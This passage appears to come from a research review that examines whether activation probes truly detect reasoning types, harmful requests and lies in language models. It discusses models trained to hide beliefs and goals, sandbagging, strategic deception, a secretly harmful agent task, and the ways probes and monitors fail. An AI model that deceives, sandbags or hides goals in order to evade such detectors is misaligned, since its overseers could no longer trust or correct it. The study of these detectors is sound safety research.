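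In their main test, Sahoo and colleagues tried to subtract the effect of format. For each question, they recorded the source, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They used ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to predict the activation from these three variables, then subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on the remainders identified the type of reasoning with about 33.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 33.3%. They concluded that format accounts for the entire separation between the types of reasoning.

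The accuracy would have fallen to chance in any case, because the source and the type of reasoning coincide exactly. Consider ordinary least squares with the source as the only variable. The best prediction for a question is then the average activation of all the questions from its source. Writing $\mu_{k(i)}$ for that average, where $k(i)$ is the source of question $i$, the remainder is

$$r_i = h_i - \mu_{k(i)}.$$

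With ordinary least squares, the remainders for each source average zero, even when the regression also includes the number of options and the response length, because the remainders are uncorrelated with every variable in the regression. The penalty in ridge regression leaves a small part of the original differences between sources. Since each source supplies exactly one type of reasoning, the regression removes nearly all the difference between the averages for deductive, inductive and abductive questions, whatever caused it.

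A linear probe then has nothing to work with. Suppose that all its weights are zero, so that it gives each type a probability of one third. Let $y_{ik}$ be 1 if question $i$ is of type $k$ and 0 otherwise. With equal numbers of each type, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights for type $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} - y_{ik}\right) r_i \;=\; \tfrac{1}{3}\,\bar r - \tfrac{1}{3}\,\bar r_k \;=\; 0,$$

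where $\bar r$ is the average of all the remainders and $\bar r_k$ is the average for type $k$. The loss of logistic regression is shaped like a bowl, so a point where the slope is zero is the minimum. The best linear probe therefore ignores the activations. In cross-validation, the probe trains on 600 questions at a time, and their averages are only close to zero. But the leftover differences are accidents of the split and do not help with held-out questions.

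The imaginary model with two numbers in its activation is another example of this. In that model, $c$ stood for whether a prompt was a test question and $f$ for whether it had a multiple-choice layout, and the two always agreed in the training data. The table shows what remains of three activations after regressing them on $f$.

| Activation | What it carries | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| $(c,\; 0)$ | Only the concept | $(0,\; 0)$ |
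| $(0,\; 3f)$ | Only the layout | $(0,\; 0)$ |
| $(c,\; 3f)$ | Both | $(0,\; 0)$ |

Probe accuracy would fall to chance even for a model whose activations carry only the concept $c$, because $f$ predicts $c$ perfectly. The drop from 100% to chance is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that Qwen3-14B represents reasoning types.

Sahoo and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They write that including the source may remove genuine signal, and suggest that future work remove only the number of options and the response length. This would be an improvement, but the results would still be hard to interpret. The number of options identifies every αNLI question, so removing it would also remove any average difference between abductive reasoning and the rest. Removing response length could discard real differences too, because some types of reasoning may take more words.

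The study also reports that a classifier given only the number of options was 33.3% accurate. This is probably a mistake, because a classifier with no information would score the same. A classifier given the number of options could get all 250 two-option questions right by labeling them abductive. It could also get 250 of the 500 four-option questions right by giving them all one of the other two labels, for a total of 500 out of 750, or 66.7%.

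But the number of options cannot explain the whole separation, because a probe was still almost perfect when Sahoo and colleagues used only the four-option questions. They attribute this to differences in vocabulary, syntax and subject between LogiQA and ARC. That is plausible, since LogiQA has logic passages and ARC has school science questions, but a difference between deductive and inductive reasoning would give the same result.

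A better argument against the reasoning interpretation is that the labels are imperfect. Sahoo and colleagues note that ARC questions may involve a mix of reasoning types. If some require deduction, a probe that detected the type of reasoning should label them deductive and be marked wrong, while a probe that detected the benchmark would not make these errors. The perfect score therefore suggests that the probe detected the benchmark, though the argument would be stronger if someone had checked how many ARC questions are deductive.

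Sahoo and colleagues also looked at the model's behavior. They compared its written solutions with short descriptions of the three types of reasoning, using the model's own activations to measure similarity. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. They conclude that the model uses much the same strategy for all three types. But with hundreds of solutions, a result nine points above chance is unlikely to be luck, so the solutions do seem to differ somewhat between types. They also acknowledge that the measure is crude and could miss real differences.

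They also tried steering the model from one type of reasoning towards another while it retried questions it had got wrong. It answered 40.0% correctly, compared with 31.7% with random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the real one, which gives $p = 6/21 \approx 0.286$. The experiment used at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed an effect. Together, the results undermine the claim that the perfect score reveals separate types of reasoning, but they do not show that the model lacks them.

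### Harmful requests

Probes that detect harmful requests have a similar problem, because the harmful and harmless examples usually come from different collections. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine classifier that used the last layer's activation at the last token. The probes were always more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

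The probes' accuracy fell sharply on new collections of prompts. They were trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and one of two sets of harmful questions. They correctly classified as harmless 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. But they caught at most 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and at most 43% of those in AdvBench, and in the worst cases almost none.

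Because each new collection was entirely harmful or entirely harmless, the low accuracy could come from a threshold that did not suit the new data rather than from a failure to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. An AUROC for AdvBench and Dolly together would show whether the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues have other evidence that wording matters. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which see only how often words and short phrases occur, on the same collections. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%, so the probes could score as high as they did using only words and short phrases. This doesn't prove that they do, because a property that is easy to guess from words can also be present in the activations in a richer form. Probes on the first layer of three models, where the model has done very little processing,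 were also 94% to 98% accurate.

In the most informative experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts with something harmless while preserving the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had been almost perfect on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful.

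GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions to remove the characteristic phrasing while keeping their meaning. The probes classified most of these reworded prompts as harmless. The experiment varies both content and phrasing, but Wang and colleagues report only three of the four combinations. The table gives the share of prompts that probes trained with Alpaca flagged as harmful, for AdvBench and HarmBench.

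| Content | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Nearly all | Not reported |
| Harmless | 64% to 79% | 0% to 17% |

Phrasing clearly has a large effect, since rewording the harmless prompts changed the probes' classification of most of them. Content also has an effect, since replacing the harmful content but keeping the original phrasing changed the classification of roughly a fifth to a third of the prompts. Harmful requests with reworded phrasing weren't tested, but they would help to show how much the probes depend on each. If the probes classified most of these requests as harmless, they would be relying almost entirely on phrasing. If they still classified most of them as harmful, either harmful content or the original phrasing would be enough to produce that classification.

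Some of the effect of content may come from individual words. Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on harmless questions that contain threatening words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

The models may still be able to recognise harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them to classify prompts directly, they were 96.5% to 100% accurate on each of four collections (Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench). Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. The conclusion is probably right, but this comparison is weak support for it, because a model could sort these collections quite well by vocabulary, as the word-count classifiers did. Asking the models to classify the harmless rewrites would have been a better test.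 Asking a model to classify a prompt may also lead it to work out something that its activations would not otherwise contain.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along the directions in which they vary most. The harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites lay close together, while prompts from new collections formed separate clusters, so phrasing and source seem to account for much of the variation. Such a plot can easily miss a concept that accounts for less of the variation, as it would in the imaginary model, where the layout has three times the scale of the concept. Training a probe to separate the harmful prompts from their harmless rewrites would test for harmfulness more directly, because both sets have the same phrasing. The probe could still succeed by detecting individual words such as "bomb".

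Some evidence suggests that probes for harmful requests detect more than words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested them on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, and they clearly outperformed classifiers that used only the words. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. The paper concludes that the probes detect something beyond the words "only partly". This fits the results of Wang and colleagues better than the view that such probes detect only surface features.

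### A separate model for each concept

A confound can also lie in the model, even when every prompt is the same. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, mainly study activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They needed models with a known secret, so they fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each copy learned not to say its secret word, which was "book", "flag", "leaf", "moon" or "wave". They trained four copies for each word, which differed in how readily they gave hints and in how much ordinary conversation their training included.

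Bersia and Gaintseva then trained linear probes to predict the secret word from the activations, with the original model as a sixth class. Accuracy was at least 98.3% in every setting, compared with 16.7% by chance. It was 100% when every copy processed the same request for a hint followed by the same neutral replies, such as "I understand", and between 98.3% and 99.7% on unrelated prompts, such as "What is 15 times 27?". This might suggest that the copies represent their secret word even while doing arithmetic.

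When the replies were fixed, the text was identical for every copy, so it cannot explain the result. But fine-tuning changes each copy's weights, which gives its activations a distinctive signature. A probe could learn to recognise the 20 copies and memorise the word that goes with each, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes could memorise a tag for each word. Cross-validation could not detect this, because the held-out activations came from the same copies as the training activations. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect such signatures.

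They also tested whether a probe fitted to copies trained in one way could identify the secret words of copies trained in another. This check is more demanding because memorising one copy's signature should not help with a different copy. They report that the probes transferred across many of these conditions, which suggests that copies with the same secret word have something in common, though not necessarily the word itself. The less forthcoming copies were trained on the same kind of hints as the others, plus refusals, so all the copies for "leaf" may share traces of having trained on text about leaves. The check also left out the unrelated prompts, where the claim about secret words is most surprising.

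A different measurement casts doubt on that claim. Bersia and Gaintseva subtracted the original model's average activation from that of each fine-tuned copy and passed the difference through the model's output layer, which turns an activation into a ranking of possible next words. The secret word ranked high when cooperative copies were giving hints. On unrelated prompts it ranked much lower, in some settings about as low as with shuffled labels. The output layer may miss information that the model stores in another form. Even so, the probes scored almost as well on arithmetic as on hints, as one would expect if they were recognising the copies.

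## Do probes that separate lies from honest answers detect lying?

Most researchers who build lie detectors define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. By that definition, a model that refuses to name its secret word is withholding something but not necessarily lying. Several groups have reported probes that separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly, and others have since tried to find out what those probes detect.

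The work began with probes for truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without labels, and Marks and Tegmark built datasets of simple statements about where cities are and what Spanish words mean. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed when Levinstein and Herrmann negated statements from the training data.

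Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The true sentences are then exactly those that pair a city with its own country. "Paris is not in France" also pairs a city with its own country, but it is false, so a probe that detects the pairing will classify it as true. Including negated sentences in the training data removes this confound.

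A probe that handled negation perfectly would still not be a lie detector. Someone who repeats a popular misconception says something false without lying, and a liar with bad information may accidentally say something true.

### Probes trained on deceptive instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried to detect deception in a model's own replies. One of their two training sets contains factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the other contains short role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or deceive someone. They then tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging).

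The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. This is better evidence than a score on held-out data, because a report to a manager about a stock trade shares little wording or layout with a statement about blue whales.

The reported share of deceptive replies caught may be too high, however. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code did not set the threshold as the paper described. It pooled token scores from all the ordinary replies instead of first averaging the scores within each reply. Correcting this cut the share caught on the role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2% but did not affect the AUROC figures.

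*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., Apollo Research, 2025) lists several failures of its probe. The probe flagged replies in which the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. Sometimes the scores of individual tokens looked reasonable, but averaging them misclassified the reply. The probe also flagged some honest replies for no apparent reason.

The probe trained on instructions gave much lower scores to ordinary chat replies that had nothing to do with deception, so Apollo Research suggests that it may partly detect text *about* deception. The probe trained on role-playing separated honest from deceptive replies well but did not separate deceptive replies from ordinary chat. If both probes had isolated the same signal for deception, they should have made more similar mistakes.

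The model's deceptive actions were also generally obvious from the complete transcript, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. GPT-4o, which read only the transcripts, did about as well as the best probes. A probe could therefore reach these scores by detecting what any careful reader would notice. The researchers call such probes promising but not yet a robust defence.

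### Lies and honest answers after the same prompt

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests probes on models that play characters with false beliefs. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models answered about 1,500 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. The 15 characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. One of the researchers checked the 8,916 answers by hand.

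The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is debatable, since an actor who delivers a false line is not lying. The researchers chose it because a false answer can harm the user whatever the model's reason for giving it.

Most of the probes from earlier work initially had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so the prompt alone predicted the label perfectly. The researchers therefore inserted both true and false answers after the character's prompt, so that a probe that only detects the prompt couldn't tell them apart.

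They also built three datasets in which truth goes against something that usually accompanies it:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
- In the belief test, the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but nothing tells the model to express it.
- In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule. For example, the question asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two replies are "(13)" and "[11]".

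The table gives the AUROC for Llama, with true answers as the positive examples.

| The probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
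| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes minus no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes minus no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
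| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the compliance scores are close to 0 rather than 0.5. A score of 0.032 means the probe almost always ranked "[11]" above "(13)", so it must respond strongly to something that correlates with following the instruction. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on this test, and it mostly ranked the 15 characters' answers backwards when the prompts differed.

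A probe's score depends on more than its training data. The two probes trained on instructions used almost the same data, but one scored 0.824 with the same prompt and the other 0.438. They differ in one word of the instruction, in the fitting method and possibly in the layer. A result from one instruction-trained probe therefore may not hold for another.

A probe could also fail with the same prompt because it follows the character's beliefs. To a flat-earther, "the Earth is round" is the false answer. The probe trained on "Did you lie?" scored 0.328 with the same prompt, but probably not for this reason, because it scored 0.993 on the belief test, where following the character would have given a low score. On Gemma 4, it was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 with the same prompt. The researchers conclude that other confounds probably remain undiscovered.

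Their new probe is also linear. They trained it on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, in affirmative and negated form, and on questions that the model is told to answer wrongly. For those questions, the true answer breaks the instruction and the model gives over 99% of the probability to the false one, so truth no longer goes together with compliance or likelihood. The probe unsurprisingly passes tests for the confounds that its training data removed. Its score of 0.976 with the same prompt is more informative, because its training data contained none of the 15 characters.

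This result also shows that the other probes failed even though Llama's activations contained the distinction between true and false answers in a form that a linear probe could use. As with the imaginary model whose activations carried both concept and layout, the information was there, but the older probes relied on other features. The new probe, however, may detect only whether an answer is correct. The study left out questions that the assistant got wrong, so we can't tell from its data how the probe would classify an honest mistake.

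### Clues in the text

The text before a lie often contains evidence of it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out tokens that gave direct evidence of the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, reduced the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

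They also trained models to show the behaviours without mentioning them. On these models, the AUROC for bias fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58, and the AUROC for sandbagging fell from 0.89 to 0.51. This suggests that the probes mostly responded to what the text said. However, a model trained to give wrong answers may do so automatically, without intending to underperform, in which case the probe had nothing to detect.

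A detector can also separate deceptive texts from honest ones by recognising which model wrote them. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that works on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a piece of text. It caught 89% of deceptive texts when the data came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. It could also tell one model's honest texts from another's, so it had learned to recognise the author. The detector does not use the suspect model's activations, so the result is not direct evidence about activation probes.

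Activation probes can fail in the same way, and the probes for secret words on fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B may have done so. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing texts from the same model and checking whether the detector finds a difference between two sets of honest texts.

An even stricter control is to compare lies and honest answers that use exactly the same words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) does this with part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves. In this part, a model says it does not know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge in this way, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without looking at any activations.

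The researchers then kept only replies that read "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They tested directions computed by subtracting the average activations of honest role-play characters from those of deceptive ones. On Llama and Qwen, their three main directions did no better than random directions. On Gemma, the three barely reached the top of the random range, and on Mistral, one of them exceeded it. On these lies, the role-play directions had mainly been detecting the wording of a denial.

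Al Zami and colleagues tested another direction, which worked better. They took questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places, and added the same scripted denial after each, so the denial was a lie only when the model could answer. The difference between the average activations for the two groups separated lies from honest denials on two of the four models and, narrowly, on a third.

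This direction is useful for catching lies, but it presumably represents whether the model knows the answer. When every reply denies knowing the answer, a reply is a lie only if the model does know it. A probe can therefore separate lies from honest answers with the same wording, even if the model has no specific signal for lying. The questions still differ between the two groups, so the probe might instead be detecting something about the subject matter.

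### Transfer to other kinds of lie

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* shows that probes can perform much better on held-out data from their training dataset than on other datasets. Probes trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten deception datasets. A standard probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions averaged only 0.689 across the same ten datasets, and scored 0.374 on one.

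A transfer test can rule out a confound only if the new data don't share it. The probes in *Rift* (2026) transferred between lies about geography, science and history with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations. But the same template produced the lies in all three sets. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template and leaves a test with a different format to future work.

Probes do much worse on the datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues when the model is smaller. A replication used five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained each probe on one of three datasets, covering role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 across the 30 tests on a different dataset. The models only processed replies that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had written, so they may have had no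 deceptive state to detect.

The sandbagging data are also confounded by question source, since knowing which benchmark a question came from is enough for an AUROC of 0.946. This may help explain why even the smallest model, with a billion parameters, scored at least 0.99 on held-out sandbagging examples.

Technical choices can also affect transfer. In the replication, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that was trained on role-playing had an AUROC of 0.157 on sandbagging, which means it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports 0.606 for the same model and pair of datasets, but at a layer closer to the middle. Neither probe would be a useful detector of sandbagging, but the two scores suggest different things about what the probe had learned.

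*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma 3 models scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the average AUROC back to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles absent from that data. The original probes had evidently been too narrow, although the models' activations contained the information they needed.

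More flexible detectors have the same problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole models, rather than training probes, to answer whether they had lied. Training on half of the lie types raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability transferred well to another, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Surface similarity between lies predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories did.

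### Who decides when a model is lying?

Incorrect labels may explain some of these failures. Suppose researchers train a model to say the sky is green. Cooney and colleagues point out that the model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the new claim, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex, with no belief involved. The output is the same in all three cases, but a perfect lie detector should flag only the lie.

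Researchers usually ask the same question in a neutral setting and treat the answer as the model's belief. If the model answers differently under pressure, they label that answer a lie. But the pressure may have changed the belief. A model playing a press officer might "believe" different things while in character, and a model that was unsure might revise its belief when a user disagrees.

Checks on existing labels have found many problems. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their examples with full information about how each was made, and about 25% of the labels changed. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check on a set of Llama's answers to hazardous questions from Liars' Bench. The check contradicted 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels.

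If all the disputed labels in that set were wrong, a perfect lie detector would agree with 66% of the lie labels and 87% of the honest ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, would be 76.5%. A probe that scored close to 100% would therefore be suspect, as it would be with the imperfect labels for types of reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues tried to build models whose beliefs they could verify. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide a belief. One, for example, was trained to assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the model acted on the belief elsewhere. For example, a model that assumes the user is a woman should use the feminine verb ending when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French. On questions of this kind,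 the models based on Qwen 3.6 used the gender they had been trained to assume 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those based on Qwen 3.5.

The researchers acknowledge that this method is unavoidably circular, because proving that a model believes something it denies already requires a way to detect the lie. The test set can therefore include only lies that some method can catch, and it lacks lies that leave no trace in the written reasoning.

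The study first tested detectors on 31 open models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, that were told to lie. The detectors generally did better on more capable models. But they did much worse on the models with trained-in secrets. The table gives median balanced accuracy and AUROC for two kinds of probe and for a classifier that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions.

| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
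|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe trained on instructions has an AUROC of 0.75, which shows some signal, although its accuracy of 0.52 alone would suggest almost none. The researchers had set the threshold on ordinary chat, and it did not suit the new data. A probe that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well it ranks the remaining answers.

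The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers told an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, instead of training it to, the probe trained on instructions was still at chance, so it apparently cannot detect this kind of lie. The probe on "Did you lie?" reached an accuracy of 0.85, so its lower accuracy on the trained models probably comes from the training.

Another language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. This comparison is biased in favour of the model that read the reasoning, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to select the lies.

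### Training on a wider range of falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on some of the same models. The researchers, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, trained probes to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. Their dataset has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation, so a reader can label them without guessing what the model believes. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

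About three quarters of the examples end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The table shows when the reply to that question is false.

| Earlier answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | True | False |
| Deceptive | False | True |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither the earlier answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label on its own. The label is the XOR of the two, so a probe has to detect their combination. This crossed design removes the confound that arises when training pairs differ only in the instruction. The researchers also made sure that neither conversation length nor the number of messages predicted the label.

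The researchers trained several kinds of probe, from averages of linear probes at different layers to a small transformer that takes activations from six layers and many tokens at once. In one test, a model worked as an agent on an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the model had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor given only the agent's actions. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the monitor was not given the system prompt with the secret instructions, while the agent's activations could carry traces of it.

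A probe that detects contradictions within the text might also do well on this test, so it does not fully settle whether the probes detect lying. The tests on hidden goals are more informative. The researchers asked each of eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, about the goal it had and goals it did not have. The denials look alike, but only those about the model's own goal are lies. With the written reasoning removed, the transformer probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with secrets about gender, and 0.63 on one that secretly does badly at maths.

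The eighth model provides some evidence against the possibility that the probe might be responding to each model's familiarity with its own goal, which it gained in training. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free version. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers, but only 2% of the denials to free users who asked about the same goal. If it were responding to familiarity, it should have flagged the denials in both cases. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different character with free users, and that this character does not believe it has the goal.

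The result on the maths model shows that such failures are hard to interpret. After further tests, the researchers argue that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. Its denial would then not be a lie, and the probe would be right not to flag it. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The explanation is plausible, but researchers should be wary of changing a response's label whenever it doesn't match the probe's output.

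Asking the model whether it had told the truth worked about as well as the probe. The researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The information was therefore accessible without a probe, although a model that had learned to deny its lies more consistently might be harder to catch by asking.

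### No signal, several signals or one that is hard to isolate

A probe's failure to transfer only shows that this particular probe did not rely on a general signal for lying. The many failures could still mean that models have no such signal, and that each probe detects whatever distinguishes lies from honest answers in its own dataset. The results from Hopkins and colleagues fit this explanation well, because adding more types of lie to the training data did not improve detection of new types. But the new probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* and the probes from FAR.AI did transfer to quite different data, which would be surprising if models had no general signal.

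*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues that there are several signals of deception. The researchers wrote pairs of system prompts for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, bluffs and concealment, and trained a probe on each pair. The best single probe had a mean AUROC of 0.721 over ten datasets. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

Some improvement was guaranteed, since the researchers chose the best probes after seeing the results. But the differences are not just noise. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for each type of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three by chance.

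It is less clear that the probes differ because *deception* comes in several kinds. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the researchers conclude that the probes detect different deceptive intentions. But each of the 16 pairs of prompts also has its own wording, characters and tone, which could explain the same figure. The researchers acknowledge that many of the probes did well on the same artificial datasets, which suggests that they partly share a signal. Scores were also closely correlated among the probes for six types of deception, including evasion, forgery and white lies. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data on their 31 models, the median accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

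The remaining possibility is that a shared signal exists but narrow training data fail to isolate it. Yoo and Skapars tested this idea. They trained a probe on role-playing data and split the activations into the 100 directions along which they vary most. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on replies about insider trading. A probe restricted to about a dozen well-chosen directions reached 0.929, although they still set all its weights using the role-playing data.

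They had used labelled examples of insider trading to choose those directions, so this method would not work on unknown lies. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what they seemed to encode, without seeing the new data, the AUROC was 0.881. On sandbagging, the AUROC was only 0.662, compared with 0.832 for directions chosen using labelled examples. Only five directions were useful for more than one of the three test sets. The experiment therefore shows that the probe had ignored information that transfers, but it does not show that a single signal covers every case.

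For statements that contradict what a model knows, this last explanation fits the evidence best. Removing confounds from simple facts was enough to make a linear probe work on 15 unfamiliar characters, varied styles fixed the probes on Gemma 3, and FAR.AI's probes kept improving as the training data grew to 153,000 examples. The failure that Hopkins and colleagues report is harder to explain this way. However, about a quarter of their original labels failed review, and their detectors had to answer questions about the model's own reasons, which the model may be unable to access.

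These better probes probably all detect a signal that a statement conflicts with what the model represents as true, whether or not the model uses that signal to produce its output. Such a conflict is only part of what people usually mean by lying. An actor's lines can produce the same conflict without any intention to deceive, and a press officer can mislead the public using only true statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately left deception by true statements out of their training data, so their results do not show whether a probe could detect it.

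## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe may detect a real conflict between a statement and what the model represents as true, but that signal might have no effect on what the model writes. To find out, researchers shift an activation along the probe's direction and check whether the model's output changes.

### Removing a direction and adding one

Ablation removes a direction from the activations. The researcher scales the probe's weights to length 1, which gives $\hat r = w / \lVert w \rVert$, and runs a prompt through the model up to the chosen layer. There the researcher replaces the activation $h$ with

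$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

The number $\hat r \cdot h$ measures how far the activation extends along the direction. The formula subtracts that component and leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged. The later layers then use $h'$. Since $\hat r \cdot h' = 0$ for every prompt, the original probe gives every prompt the same score. Researchers often repeat the step at every layer and token position, because later layers could otherwise add the information back.

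Steering adds the direction instead:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat r.$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the activation towards the probe's positive class, and a negative $\alpha$ moves it away. A natural size for $\alpha$ is the distance between the average activations in the two conditions. Much larger values produce activations unlike any that the later layers normally receive.

| Intervention | Behaviour changes as predicted | Behaviour does not change |
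|---|---|---|
| Ablation | On these prompts, the behaviour depended on something along the direction | The behaviour did not need the direction, or the model holds the same information elsewhere |
| Steering | Later layers can respond to the direction | Later layers do not respond at this layer and size, or other copies of the information outweigh the change |

The two tests can give different results. If a model normally gets its answers without using a direction, adding that direction can still change the answers, even though removing it makes no difference.

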